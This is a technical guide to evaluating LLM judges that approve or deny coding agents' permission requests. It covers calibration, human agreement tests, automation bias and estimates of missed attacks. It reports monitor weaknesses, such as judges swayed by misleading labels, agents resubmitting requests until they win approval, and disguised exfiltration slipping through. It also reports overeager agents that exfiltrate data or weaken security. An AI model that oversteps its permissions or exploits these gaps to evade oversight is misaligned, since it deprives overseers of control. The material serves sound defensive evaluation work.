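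Many judges state a confidence with each verdict, and a company may hope to act only on the confident ones. To check whether the numbers mean anything, the team groups verdicts by stated confidence and calculates how often each group was right. A judge is well calibrated if about 90% of its verdicts at 0.9 are correct. Suppose the judge denied 200 requests at confidence 0.9, of which people also denied 150, and 100 requests at 0.6, of which people also denied 50. The higher number does mark the safer verdicts, but both are too high, since the matching shares are 75% and 50%. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps weighted by group size:

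$$\tfrac{200}{300}\,|0.75 - 0.9| + \tfrac{100}{300}\,|0.50 - 0.6| \approx 0.13$$

The team should check calibration separately for approvals and denials. Humans approved 97% of the requests in this log, so a judge that approved everything at confidence 0.97 would otherwise look perfectly calibrated. To check whether the judge's confidence matches how often it is correct, rather than how often it agrees with humans, the team needs reference verdicts.

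### Breaking the log down by type of action

The totals can also hide large differences between types of request. Here is one way in which the same 10,000 requests might divide:

| Type of request | Both approve | Judge alone denies | Human alone denies | Both deny | Agreement | Human denials matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 6,850 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 99.1% | 90% |
| Edits outside permitted folders | 2,290 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 98.8% | 89% |
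| Uploads to outside sites | 460 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 81.7% | 27% |

The judge also denies about nine in ten of the shell commands and file edits that people deny, but it approves most of the uploads they deny. McNemar's statistic is 27 for shell commands, where the judge is stricter than people, and 23 for uploads, where it is more lenient. These differences cancel out across the whole log, where the statistic is 0. A company with these results might consider giving the judge some authority over shell commands, and would look for the fault in its upload policy.

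hamel.dev suggests the same kind of breakdown. It helps to fix the categories in advance. With forty of them, a couple will show a "significant" difference by luck alone, and a category with five denials can't support any conclusion about denials.

### Running the same case again

The same judge can return different verdicts on identical evidence, so part of its disagreement with people may be random. To measure this, the team takes a few hundred stored cases, runs each perhaps five times with the live settings, and reports the share of cases in which the verdict changed between runs. The team should also report how often two runs of the same case give different verdicts, because the share of cases with a changed verdict grows with the number of runs.

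A low rate of disagreement between runs can also be misleading when it is measured over the whole log. Suppose the judge makes the same decision every time on 9,900 requests and denies each of the other 100 about half the time. Two runs will then differ on about 50 requests, only 0.5% of the log. But those unstable requests supply about 50 of the 300 denials in any one run, and about 25 of them, or roughly 8% of all denials, would become approvals in a second run. An agent that could submit one of the unstable requests five times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one approval.

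The repeat sample should include plenty of denials and disputed cases, since 300 requests drawn at random would contain only about nine human denials. The team should still calculate agreement from the first verdict on each case. It can use the majority verdict from five runs only if the company also plans to run the live judge five times per request.

Small changes of wording can shift a judge's ratings much more than rerunning it does. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, tested this on plans for defending a network. They described seven attacks, such as a ransomware campaign and a break-in at a cloud provider's customer, as graphs of the steps an attacker could take. For each attack and budget, four language models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) rated eight sets of security controls on a six-step scale from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6). One set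 was the mathematical optimum for the graph, and another was deliberately bad.

With neutral names, the bad plan scored 1.76 on average over 108 ratings, and the optimum scored 4.82. Renaming the bad plan "optimal defender", with nothing else changed, raised its score to 3.44. In 26% of comparisons, the renamed plan scored higher than the real optimum had under a neutral name. Giving the optimum a bad name lowered its score by only 0.44.

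The instructions also affected how much the name misled the models. When the prompt no longer told the models to judge plans by how much they reduced risk, the mislabelled plan beat the optimum in 43% of comparisons. When the researchers also asked for numbers instead of labels and dropped the request to use the whole range, it won 71%. Because that last step changed two things, the numerical scale may not explain the whole increase.

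The "optimum" is optimal only under the researchers' assumptions about how well each control works, but this doesn't weaken the finding about names, because the plan was identical in both conditions. A bigger limitation for a shadow trial is that Malacaria and Zhang tested ratings of whole defence plans. A judge given a written policy and a yes-or-no question may be less influenced by names. The models they used are also no longer the newest. Still, security cases contain many similar labels, such as an alert marked "low severity" or a command that an agent describes as "routine cleanup".

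A team can test its own judge by changing only such a label in stored cases and counting how many verdicts change. Only changes beyond the repeat rate count as an effect of the label. The test is for wording that should make no difference under the policy. Some labels are real evidence, such as a severity score from a reliable detector, and the judge should respond to them.

### How well people agree with each other

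People are also inconsistent. In hamel.dev's example, the expert whose verdicts served as the standard read the judge's explanations and noticed that he had judged some borderline cases inconsistently. It makes little sense to demand that a judge match one person more closely than a second competent person would.

The ordinary log can't show how often analysts agree with each other, because usually only one person decides each request. The team has to give a sample of cases to several analysts, who decide independently and without seeing the judge's verdict. If one analyst matches only 70% of another's denials, the judge's 67% is close to human performance, but if analysts match 95% of each other's denials, the judge is far behind. The team should compare the judge and the analysts on the same cases, since all these measures change with the mix of cases.

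*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a pass-or-fail statistical test. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the others. It needs at least three annotators and, in most of the paper's experiments, 50 to 100 cases.

Suppose Ana and Ben deny a request, Carla approves it, and the judge denies it. With Carla left out, the judge matches both remaining people and Carla matches neither, so the judge wins. With Ana left out, the judge and Ana each match Ben but not Carla. That is a tie, and a tie counts for both sides. Over all cases, $\rho^f_j$ is the share in which the judge does at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ is the share in which person $j$ does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if the data reject the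 hypothesis

$$H_0: \rho^f_j \le \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

at the 5% level, after a correction for testing several people. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for the model being cheaper than a person. The recommended values are 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers. So the better and more expensive the people, the further the judge may fall short of them and still pass. That may suit a research project that labels restaurant reviews, but in security a mistake can easily cost more than the analyst's wages. A security team should probably choose a much smaller value, which Calderon and colleagues accept if the user can justify it.

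Rare denials cause a more serious problem. If three analysts agree on all of 100 random requests from the log and deny three, a judge that approves everything ties with each analyst on 97 requests and loses on three. The gap between $\rho^h_j$ and $\rho^f_j$ is 0.03, well inside even the strictest recommended allowance, so this useless judge passes. In the researchers' own data, a weak model passed on one task largely because it nearly always gave the top score, which people gave 89% of the time. The researchers propose reweighting the cases to correct for this. A security team can also select a sample with many more denials and look at results for denials separately.

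The original test also requires the same people to label every case, which is awkward for a team that works in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the cases, draws three human verdicts for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It then compares agreement within the mixed groups with agreement within the all-human groups. The model passes if the test shows that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. The measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance much as kappa does, so a model gets less credit for always giving the most common verdict. In the example with three denials in 100 requests, swapping in the judge that approves everything lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.49.

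Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With their standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and the result depended mainly on the task. Every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging persuasiveness. On one set of images with known correct labels, the models passed in eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people and in none of the 36 that were less accurate. About 100 cases were often enough for the test, but tasks with two possible answers, such as approve or deny, need more. Neither these tasks nor the ten datasets in the original study involved security decisions.

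Both tests assume that the human reviewers' shared judgment is a good guide to the right answer. If the reviewers barely agree, passing means little, and Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2. For a team with only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest checking whether the judge or less experienced staff match the expert more closely. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If three tired reviewers approve the upload to a public site because the command looks familiar, the judge's score goes up when it approves the upload too. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the reviewers.

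## Finding out who was right when judge and human disagree

Anthropic has measured how often people approve dangerous requests. For an experiment published in August 2026, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Claude Code's own judge, called auto mode, judged the same commands.

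| | Judge blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocks** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester allows** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Every command the testers reviewed was dangerous by design, so the correct verdict was always to block. Judge and tester gave the same verdict on 247 commands (23.5%), and Cohen's kappa was about 0.02. In an ordinary log, agreement this low would suggest that the judge was broken, but here the judge was right in 800 of the 806 disagreements. Agreement was low because the testers kept approving commands they should have blocked. Their miss rate was 86.4%, compared with 11.0% for the judge.

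Adding the testers' decisions to the judge's would have helped very little. If either could block a command, together they would have blocked 943, raising the blocking rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked 15% of the commands the judge blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, and the 5% is rough because it represents six commands. The commands the judge allowed may have looked less alarming to everyone.

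Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth one, which would explain part of the drop.

The experiment can't show how often the judge blocks harmless commands, because the comparison didn't include any. A judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The company that ran the study also makes the judge, and it published the result while announcing that the judge would become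 the default. Where the danger is blatant, the gap between 14% and 89% is probably too wide for these problems to account for. The result is much weaker evidence about subtle cases, such as an upload to a site that might or might not be public.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click without reading. The experiment makes that plausible, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because most prompts are harmless and a careful person would approve those too. Suppose 30 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and two people each deny 300, so both approve 97%. One could catch all 30 harmful prompts while the other catches only 4, roughly the testers' rate.

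The company also points out that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so 39% isn't a benchmark for the share of commands a careful person would refuse.

The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. In the same data, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If users mostly silence the prompts they would always approve, the remaining prompts are less routine, and the 97% is a bit more worrying than it first appears. To find out whether people are careless, a company needs to know what they approved. That requires either seeded cases (test cases with a known answer) or a review of real ones.

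### Reviewing disputed cases blind

People who weren't involved in the original decisions have to review the disputes in an ordinary log. The invented log of 10,000 permission requests contained 200 disputes: 100 requests that only the judge denied and 100 that only the human denied. If there are too many to review, the team can draw a random sample from each group.

The reviewers shouldn't see either verdict or know which one came from the model. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, describes a simple way to do this. Participants had explained in writing which advisor they preferred. The researchers shuffled the 95 explanations, gave them neutral identifiers, and kept each participant's choice in a separate key that no coder saw. Three coders then labelled every explanation independently, and a label counted if at least two coders applied it.

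Before reviewers see the disputed security decisions, a script can give each case a random number and remove both verdicts, the judge's reason and confidence, the decision time and the name of the person who decided. The script should also mix in some cases on which the judge and human agreed. Otherwise, the reviewers will know that either the judge or the human denied each request, and may start looking for reasons to deny it themselves.

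Each reviewer then gives two verdicts. The first uses only the evidence snapshot from the time of the decision. After recording it, the reviewer sees any later evidence, such as the result of an investigation or an email clearing a report for publication, and gives a final verdict, which becomes the reference verdict. In the upload example, a reviewer might first deny the request, then approve it after seeing the later evidence. In that case, the developer was right, but the judge's input didn't contain the evidence that showed this. Keeping both verdicts helps distinguish bad reasoning by the judge from missing information.

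Later facts need some care. If an agent published an access token and nobody happened to use it, the request was still harmful.

hamel.dev recommends that the reviewer also write a critique of each case, detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and that all the material fit on one screen so that the reviewer doesn't have to hunt for it. The written reasons are useful when two reviewers reach the same verdict on different grounds, since one of them may have misread the policy.

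The guide would have a single "principal domain expert" make all of these judgments, partly because a group will never agree on everything. That makes sense for judging whether a product's answers are good enough, where one person's standard can be the target. In a security dispute, a second reviewer is worth the extra effort, because if two competent people disagree about a case, neither the judge nor the original decider made an obvious mistake. A third reviewer can then settle the disagreement, ideally by deciding before reading what the first two wrote. None of the three should have made the original decision or written the judge's policy.

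Reviewing 200 disputes with 50 agreed cases mixed in takes two reviewers about 42 hours in total, if each spends five minutes per case and before any tie-breaks. A team without that much time could have one expert review every case and a second review a random sample, which would at least show how often the two differ.

Language models are a safer choice for gathering facts that emerge later than for deciding whether the judge or the human was right. A model that reviews a judge from the same family may well repeat the judge's mistakes. The coders in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* were two Claude models and a GPT model, and they agreed almost perfectly, with a pooled kappa of 0.96. But they were sorting short texts by theme, and their agreement with each other doesn't show that they were right.

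The coders' kappa was at least 0.93 for every label except "general quality", where it fell to 0.67. Even very consistent coders disagree more when a category is vague, and security policies contain many vague phrases, such as "sensitive data" and "trusted destination".

Reviewers need a third option besides "approve" and "deny" for cases that the policy doesn't settle. For example, a data policy may forbid publishing internal reports without saying when a report stops being internal. If reviewers have to choose "approve" or "deny" in such a case, they will guess, and the guess will count as an error by the judge or the human. Reviewers should have to name the missing rule, so that they don't use the third option for every hard case. The team reports these cases separately and sends them to whoever owns the policy.

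The review of the 200 disputes might come out like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Policy doesn't settle it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone denied** | 35 | 50 | 15 | 100 |
| **Human alone denied** | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

In these invented results, the humans were right in 110 disputes and the judge in 65. The judge would have let through 60 harmful requests that people stopped, and people let through 35 that it would have stopped. Suppose the reviewers' first-pass verdicts show that in 40 of the judge's 110 errors, the deciding fact wasn't in its input. The team might fix some of those by giving the judge more evidence. More evidence won't fix the other 70, which are errors of reasoning or policy.

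### Why the people deciding must not see the verdict

Seeing a recommendation makes people more likely to agree with it, even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias when the recommendation comes from a machine. A company that measures agreement in advisory mode is therefore partly measuring how much the judge's recommendations influence people.

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, measured how AI agents influence experts' judgment in an experiment published in October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess an advice programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, which means working out from data what causes what. Each analyst made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable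 options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers chose at random which option each agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it.

The analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time. That option was chosen at random, so without the agent's influence they would have picked it about half the time. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

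Experts agreed 86% of the time with random verdicts that came with persuasive arguments. A company could run a judge with no skill in advisory mode, get a similar figure, and conclude that the judge was nearly as good as its staff.

Asking people whether the judge influenced them is unreliable. In the same experiment, 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) of those who answered the closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* adds that the agent had swayed this group about as much as it swayed those who admitted its leading role. The Transmitter describes a similar experiment in which altered listing prices influenced estate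 agents as heavily as they did undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely denied it.

The 86% probably overstates how much a security judge would influence its users. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and they tested only one task. The agents also had less influence on the final recommendation, where the analysts could compare calculated results with a threshold. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that, in the researchers' main analysis, the effect on the overall recommendation narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual level ($p = 0.069$, one-tailed).

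So people may resist a bad verdict when the facts clearly contradict it, such as an "approve" on a command that deletes a live database. But disputed security cases often have arguments on both sides, which makes them more like the choices of method, where people were strongly influenced.

Advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people (also covered by TecnoAndroid). Participants answered difficult questions and could say they didn't know. The AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. With them, people said "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the suggestions, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. An analyst who sees a confident verdict might likewise stop escalating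 alerts that deserve a second look.

This can happen to skilled people too. When 50 professional readers examined mammograms with and without a computer aid, the six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the aid, according to The Transmitter.

People don't always defer, though. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment where radiologists received predictions from a tool that outperformed two thirds of them. Their performance did not improve on average, and they frequently overrode the tool when it was confident. Showing a judge's verdict to people like that may not raise agreement much, but it can still change individual decisions.

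These experiments took place in data analysis, quizzes and radiology, and the size of the effect in a security team could be quite different. A team can measure its own by giving analysts stored cases and showing the judge's verdict on a random half of them. To test whether it matters that the verdict comes from a machine, the team can borrow a design from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and randomly varied whether the score was labelled as coming from a human or an AI and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. A security team could attach a wrong "approve" or "deny" to a stored request and label it as coming from a human or an AI.

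Shadow mode hides only the judge's own verdict, and many analysts already consult other language models while they work. Earlier research cited by Thurner and colleagues found that 31% of analysts' queries at one managed security provider involved understanding a command. If an analyst asks a chatbot about a suspicious command, and the chatbot runs on the same model as the shadow judge, the analyst's agreement with the judge is no longer independent. The team could record whether the analyst used a language model and report those cases separately.

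### When the person knew something the judge didn't

In other disputes, the human is right because they have information that the judge was not given. Some of the security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed complained that language models lack knowledge of the particular organisation, though they blamed this less on the models than on their own centres' poor preparation. If nobody has written down that the backup server runs a noisy scan every Sunday, an analyst who has worked there for years will correctly close the alert, but a judge may well escalate it.

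The closest test of a model against people's own access decisions is *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users on whether an app should get access to things like the camera, location or contacts. Some requests named only the app and the permission, while others included a description of what the user was doing. Each participant first wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences. GPT-4o then ruled on the same requests and descriptions, once without the statement and once with it.

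The model matched 66% of individual decisions without the user's statement and 70% with it, so the statement removed only a small part of the disagreement. Agreement also varied widely between users, from 22% to 100% even with their statements.

Some of those users didn't follow their own rules. Of the ten people whose agreement with the model dropped most after it received their statement, some had written permissive statements and then denied most requests, or the other way round. Companies also break their own rules. If the data policy forbids all uploads to outside sites but the design team has used one for years with its manager's permission, a judge that follows the policy will deny requests that everyone else approves. The model can't determine whether the policy or the practice should change.

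After making their own decisions, participants saw up to eight of the model's decisions, with its reasons. In 611 of these cases, the participant and the model had disagreed about whether to allow the request. Participants accepted the model's decision in 49% of them, rejected it in 42% and were unsure about the rest. They accepted it about 60% of the time when the model had denied a request they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it had allowed a request they had denied.

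The participants were reviewing their own decisions after reading the opposing argument, so this result doesn't show that the model was right about half the time. Groschupp and colleagues say they cannot distinguish correct reasoning from persuasive reasoning. There is also a bias in the other direction, since people like to stand by what they have already chosen.

A better comparison is possible for 12 of the situations, where the researchers had set the expected answer by a written rule. Six requests were essential to what the user was trying to do, such as camera access for taking a picture, and six were clearly unnecessary. In the 518 disputes over these requests, the model gave the expected answer 86% of the time. For the unnecessary requests alone, the figure was 85%, yet users preferred the model's decision in only 53% of the disputes they reviewed. So the model looks far better than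 the users when judged by the researchers' rule, but only slightly better when the users do the reviewing. The rule is debatable in borderline cases, but the researchers applied it equally to both sides and had no decision of their own to defend, which is the main argument for using fresh reviewers.

The models were not always safer than the users. Without privacy statements, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied only three of the six unnecessary requests, while the majority of users denied four. Some models accepted justifications that merely sounded plausible, such as the claim that a booking app is a location-based service and so needs the user's location. The models are now old, the decisions were hypothetical and the apps were well known, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current judge in a company.

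The reasons participants gave are probably more durable, and they show that each side had information the other lacked or had overlooked. Among those who had denied a request and still rejected the model's "allow", 54% objected that the model had not properly considered their personal views. Among those who changed their minds in the same situation, the most common reason, at 46%, was what the model had pointed out about the app.

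To find out what people knew, a team can ask them, on the day of the decision, for one sentence about anything that mattered but wasn't in the request. It should ask a random sample of people, not just those who disagreed with the judge. Otherwise, staff will soon work out that being asked means the judge disagreed with them. Reviewers should also check the answers. A developer who says the company had cleared the report may be right, or may have thought of it only when asked, and the clearance email will show which.

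If the missing fact is recorded in a system, such as a list of published reports, the team can add that system to the judge's evidence. If the fact isn't recorded anywhere, somebody has to write it down or the judge will have to escalate such cases. After either change, the team should test the judge on new cases.

Even a perfect review of disputes misses cases where the judge and the human made the same mistake. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, both allowed 110 of the dangerous commands. An ordinary log would have counted those 110 as agreement, so a reviewer who looked only at disputes would not have seen them.

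## Estimating missed attacks when attacks are rare

In the invented log of 10,000 permission requests, the judge and the human both approved 9,600, and nobody knows how many of those were harmful. A shadow log alone therefore can't provide a miss rate, however long the trial runs.

### What the log leaves out

Medical screening has the same problem, because doctors mostly order biopsies for patients who test positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

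Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 in 40 patients with a normal scan have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 patients with a normal scan probably have it. By the same reasoning, so do about 67 of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan. The scan therefore finds about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

Statisticians call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales up the biopsy results in each group, as above. A security team creates the same bias if it mainly reviews denied requests. If it reviewed only the judge's denials, the judge's measured miss rate would be zero, because the judge would have denied every harmful request in the review.

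Checking every case doesn't remove the bias if some cases get a weaker check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test for a blood clot. The researchers assumed the other 74 had no clot because no signs of one appeared later. Using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes a scan appear to miss fewer clots and raise fewer false alarms than it really does. A security team introduces the same bias if it investigates every escalated alert but counts a closed alert as harmless when nothing bad happens within a month, since an intruder can easily stay quiet that long.

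Denied requests leave a different gap. If the developer denies an upload, nobody sees whether it would have leaked anything. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where the court never learns whether a defendant would have failed to return if the judge doesn't release them.

Security reviewers often have an easier task than bail researchers because they can tell what a command would have done by reading it. They don't have to run a command that deletes a live database to know that it is harmful. Access requests are harder to judge because the harm depends on what someone would have done with the access later.

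The outcomes of similar requests that people approved may be a poor substitute for the missing outcomes of denied requests, because people may have denied a request for a reason that isn't in the log. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard adjustments often fail even when the log includes everything people based their decisions on. For example, if people deny every request to change the live database, reweighting the log can't help because it has no approved requests of that kind to learn from. The paper suggests using cases on which experts are consistent. That seems reasonable for blatant cases, but it would also preserve any mistake that all the experts make.

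*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains newer statistical methods for estimating performance more rigorously when the evaluation data come from the same human decisions that the new system is supposed to improve. For most security teams, having experts review a sample is simpler.

### Auditing 10,000 requests

Suppose the company clarifies its policy, and the next month's log has the same four counts as before. Reviewers can now settle every case. They check all 400 requests that the human, the model, or both denied, and a random sample of 300 requests that both approved.

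| | In the log | Reviewed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone denied** | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| **Human alone denied** | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| **Both denied** | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| **Both approved** | 9,600 | 300 | 0 |

The reviewers found 250 harmful requests. The judge had stopped 220 of them and the humans 210. If these were all the harmful requests, the judge's recall would be 88% and the humans' 84%.

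But there may be others among the 9,300 joint approvals that nobody reviewed. If a share $h$ of all joint approvals were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be about $(1-h)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when $h$ is about 1%. With 95% confidence, then, up to about 1% of the joint approvals, or 96 requests, could be harmful. In that case there were 346 harmful requests in total:

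$$\text{Judge's recall} = \frac{220}{346} \approx 64\%, \qquad \text{humans' recall} = \frac{210}{346} \approx 61\%$$

The judge's recall is between about 64% and 88%, and the humans' is between about 61% and 84%. These ranges are wide for an audit of 700 cases. The false-block rate is much more certain, because the hidden attacks barely change it. The judge stopped 80 of roughly 9,700 harmless requests, or about 0.8%.

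The audit also provides better evidence about which of the two catches more attacks than about how many each one misses. Both missed any attacks among the joint approvals, so the comparison depends only on the 40 harmful requests that only the judge denied and the 30 that only the humans denied. McNemar's statistic is 1.4, well below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so the judge's lead could easily be due to chance.

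When a random sample of $n$ cases contains no harmful ones, the upper limit on the harmful share is roughly $3/n$. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team needs to review about 3,000 cases and find no harmful ones. At five minutes per case, that would take one reviewer 250 hours, compared with 25 hours for 300 cases. If all 3,000 were clean, the judge's recall would be between about 85% and 88%.

Finding even one harmful request in the sample of 300 would lower the best estimate of the judge's recall from 88% to 78%, because one in 300 suggests about 32 among all the joint approvals. The 95% interval for the number of harmful joint approvals would run from 1 to about 177, so the recall could be as low as 52%.

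Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had 435 participants, 122 of whom had the definitive examination. After correcting for verification bias, the study reported that the test caught 100% of cases, but a single missed case would have lowered that to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its corrected figure of 65% by only about three percentage points. The estimate is more stable when the checks find more missed cases, and even a large study may find very few.

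A team can find more missed attacks by reviewing risky requests more often. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the Begg and Greenes correction for use when the decision to check a patient depends on several test results. A security team can likewise review different groups of requests at different rates.

Suppose 460 of the joint approvals are uploads to outside sites. A random sample of 300 would include only about 14 of them. The team could instead review all 460, plus a random 300 of the other 9,140. To estimate the total number of harmful requests, it would count each harmful upload once and each other harmful request about 30 times, because it reviewed only about one in 30 of the others. This approach should find more attacks, but even if the 300 other requests are all clean, about 90 of the 9,140 could still be harmful.

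Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, takes less work. The judge stopped 180 of the 210 harmful requests that people stopped, or 86%. If it also stopped 86% of the harmful requests that people approved, there were about 257 harmful requests in total, and people and the judge both missed only about 7. But an attack that looks harmless to a person may well look harmless to the judge too, which would make this estimate too low. For the experiment with 1,053 testers, the method would have estimated that the judge and tester both missed 35 dangerous commands, when they actually both missed 110.

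OpenAI uses a language model to read the records of its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, this monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others that they hadn't. That is encouraging, but the comparison has a similar weakness because employees can report only what they notice.

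Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity in real use. These numbers include only what the monitor detected. Tarre reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. A random audit wouldn't help much at this scale, because even if reviewers checked 3,000 sessions and found no harm, there could still be 10,000 harmful sessions in every ten million.

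### Testing for misses with seeded cases

Developers therefore usually measure false blocks on real traffic, where harmless requests are plentiful, and missed attacks on seeded cases, where they can create as many as they need.

OpenAI tested its Codex judge, Auto-review, this way. The 99.1% approval rate came from real requests, but Trębacz and colleagues say the company's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations to measure safety. To measure misses, the team built synthetic cases in which an overeager agent transferred data without being asked, weakened security or did something irreversible. The judge denied 90.3% of these and missed about one in ten. The team doesn't say how many cases it used, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

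Two of the team's other results show how much the measured denial rate depends on which cases are chosen and how they are scored. On synthetic cases where hostile text had misled the agent, the judge denied 99.3% in three categories of attack, such as stealing passwords. When the team added other categories, including destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. The researchers say the judge let cases through mostly because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that they often agreed with it. If so, some of the "misses" were correct approvals of badly labelled cases.

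On a harder set of tests, the judge scored 96.1%, but it got credit for a run if it would have rejected any one of the agent's actions. If an agent takes 50 actions, the judge has 50 chances to catch it. The score may be useful if the company stops the agent at the first denial, but it isn't comparable with a miss rate for single actions.

Cursor, which makes coding software, also calls its judge Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how the company tested it. They started with about 12 hours of coding sessions by Cursor's own developers, removed duplicates of common actions, and were left with 6,122 labelled rows. They added synthetic cases for dangers that rarely appear in ordinary work, such as an agent reading passwords or changing live customer data.

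Removing duplicates leaves fewer actions to label, but the error rate then gives every distinct action equal weight, however often it occurs. If the judge wrongly blocks a command that developers run 500 times a day, that counts as one error, the same as wrongly blocking a command that somebody ran once by accident, even though the first mistake would interrupt developers far more often. A team that removes duplicates should record how often each action occurred and weight the false-block rate by those counts.

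Gomes and McPeak also had to relabel cases whenever they changed the categories in their policy. A seeded case has a known answer only under a particular version of the policy, so the team should store that version with the label. Gomes and McPeak also ran cases repeatedly. When the judge's decisions on a case were inconsistent, such as six allows and four blocks, the usual cause was a vague policy or prompt.

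Cursor reports that the judge blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Cursor doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were harmful, so neither figure is an error rate. It also doesn't report a miss rate.

Anthropic's results for its Claude Code judge are more informative because it tested the judge on both real and synthetic harmful cases. On actions from real use, the judge had a false-block rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, for example by putting a password in a web address, and disguised many of them. The judge missed 5.7% of the 1,000 attempts.

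Nine misses in 52 cases give a 95% interval for the miss rate of about 9% to 30%, compared with about 4% to 7% for the synthetic cases. The count of nine is itself approximate. The first stage's published miss rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

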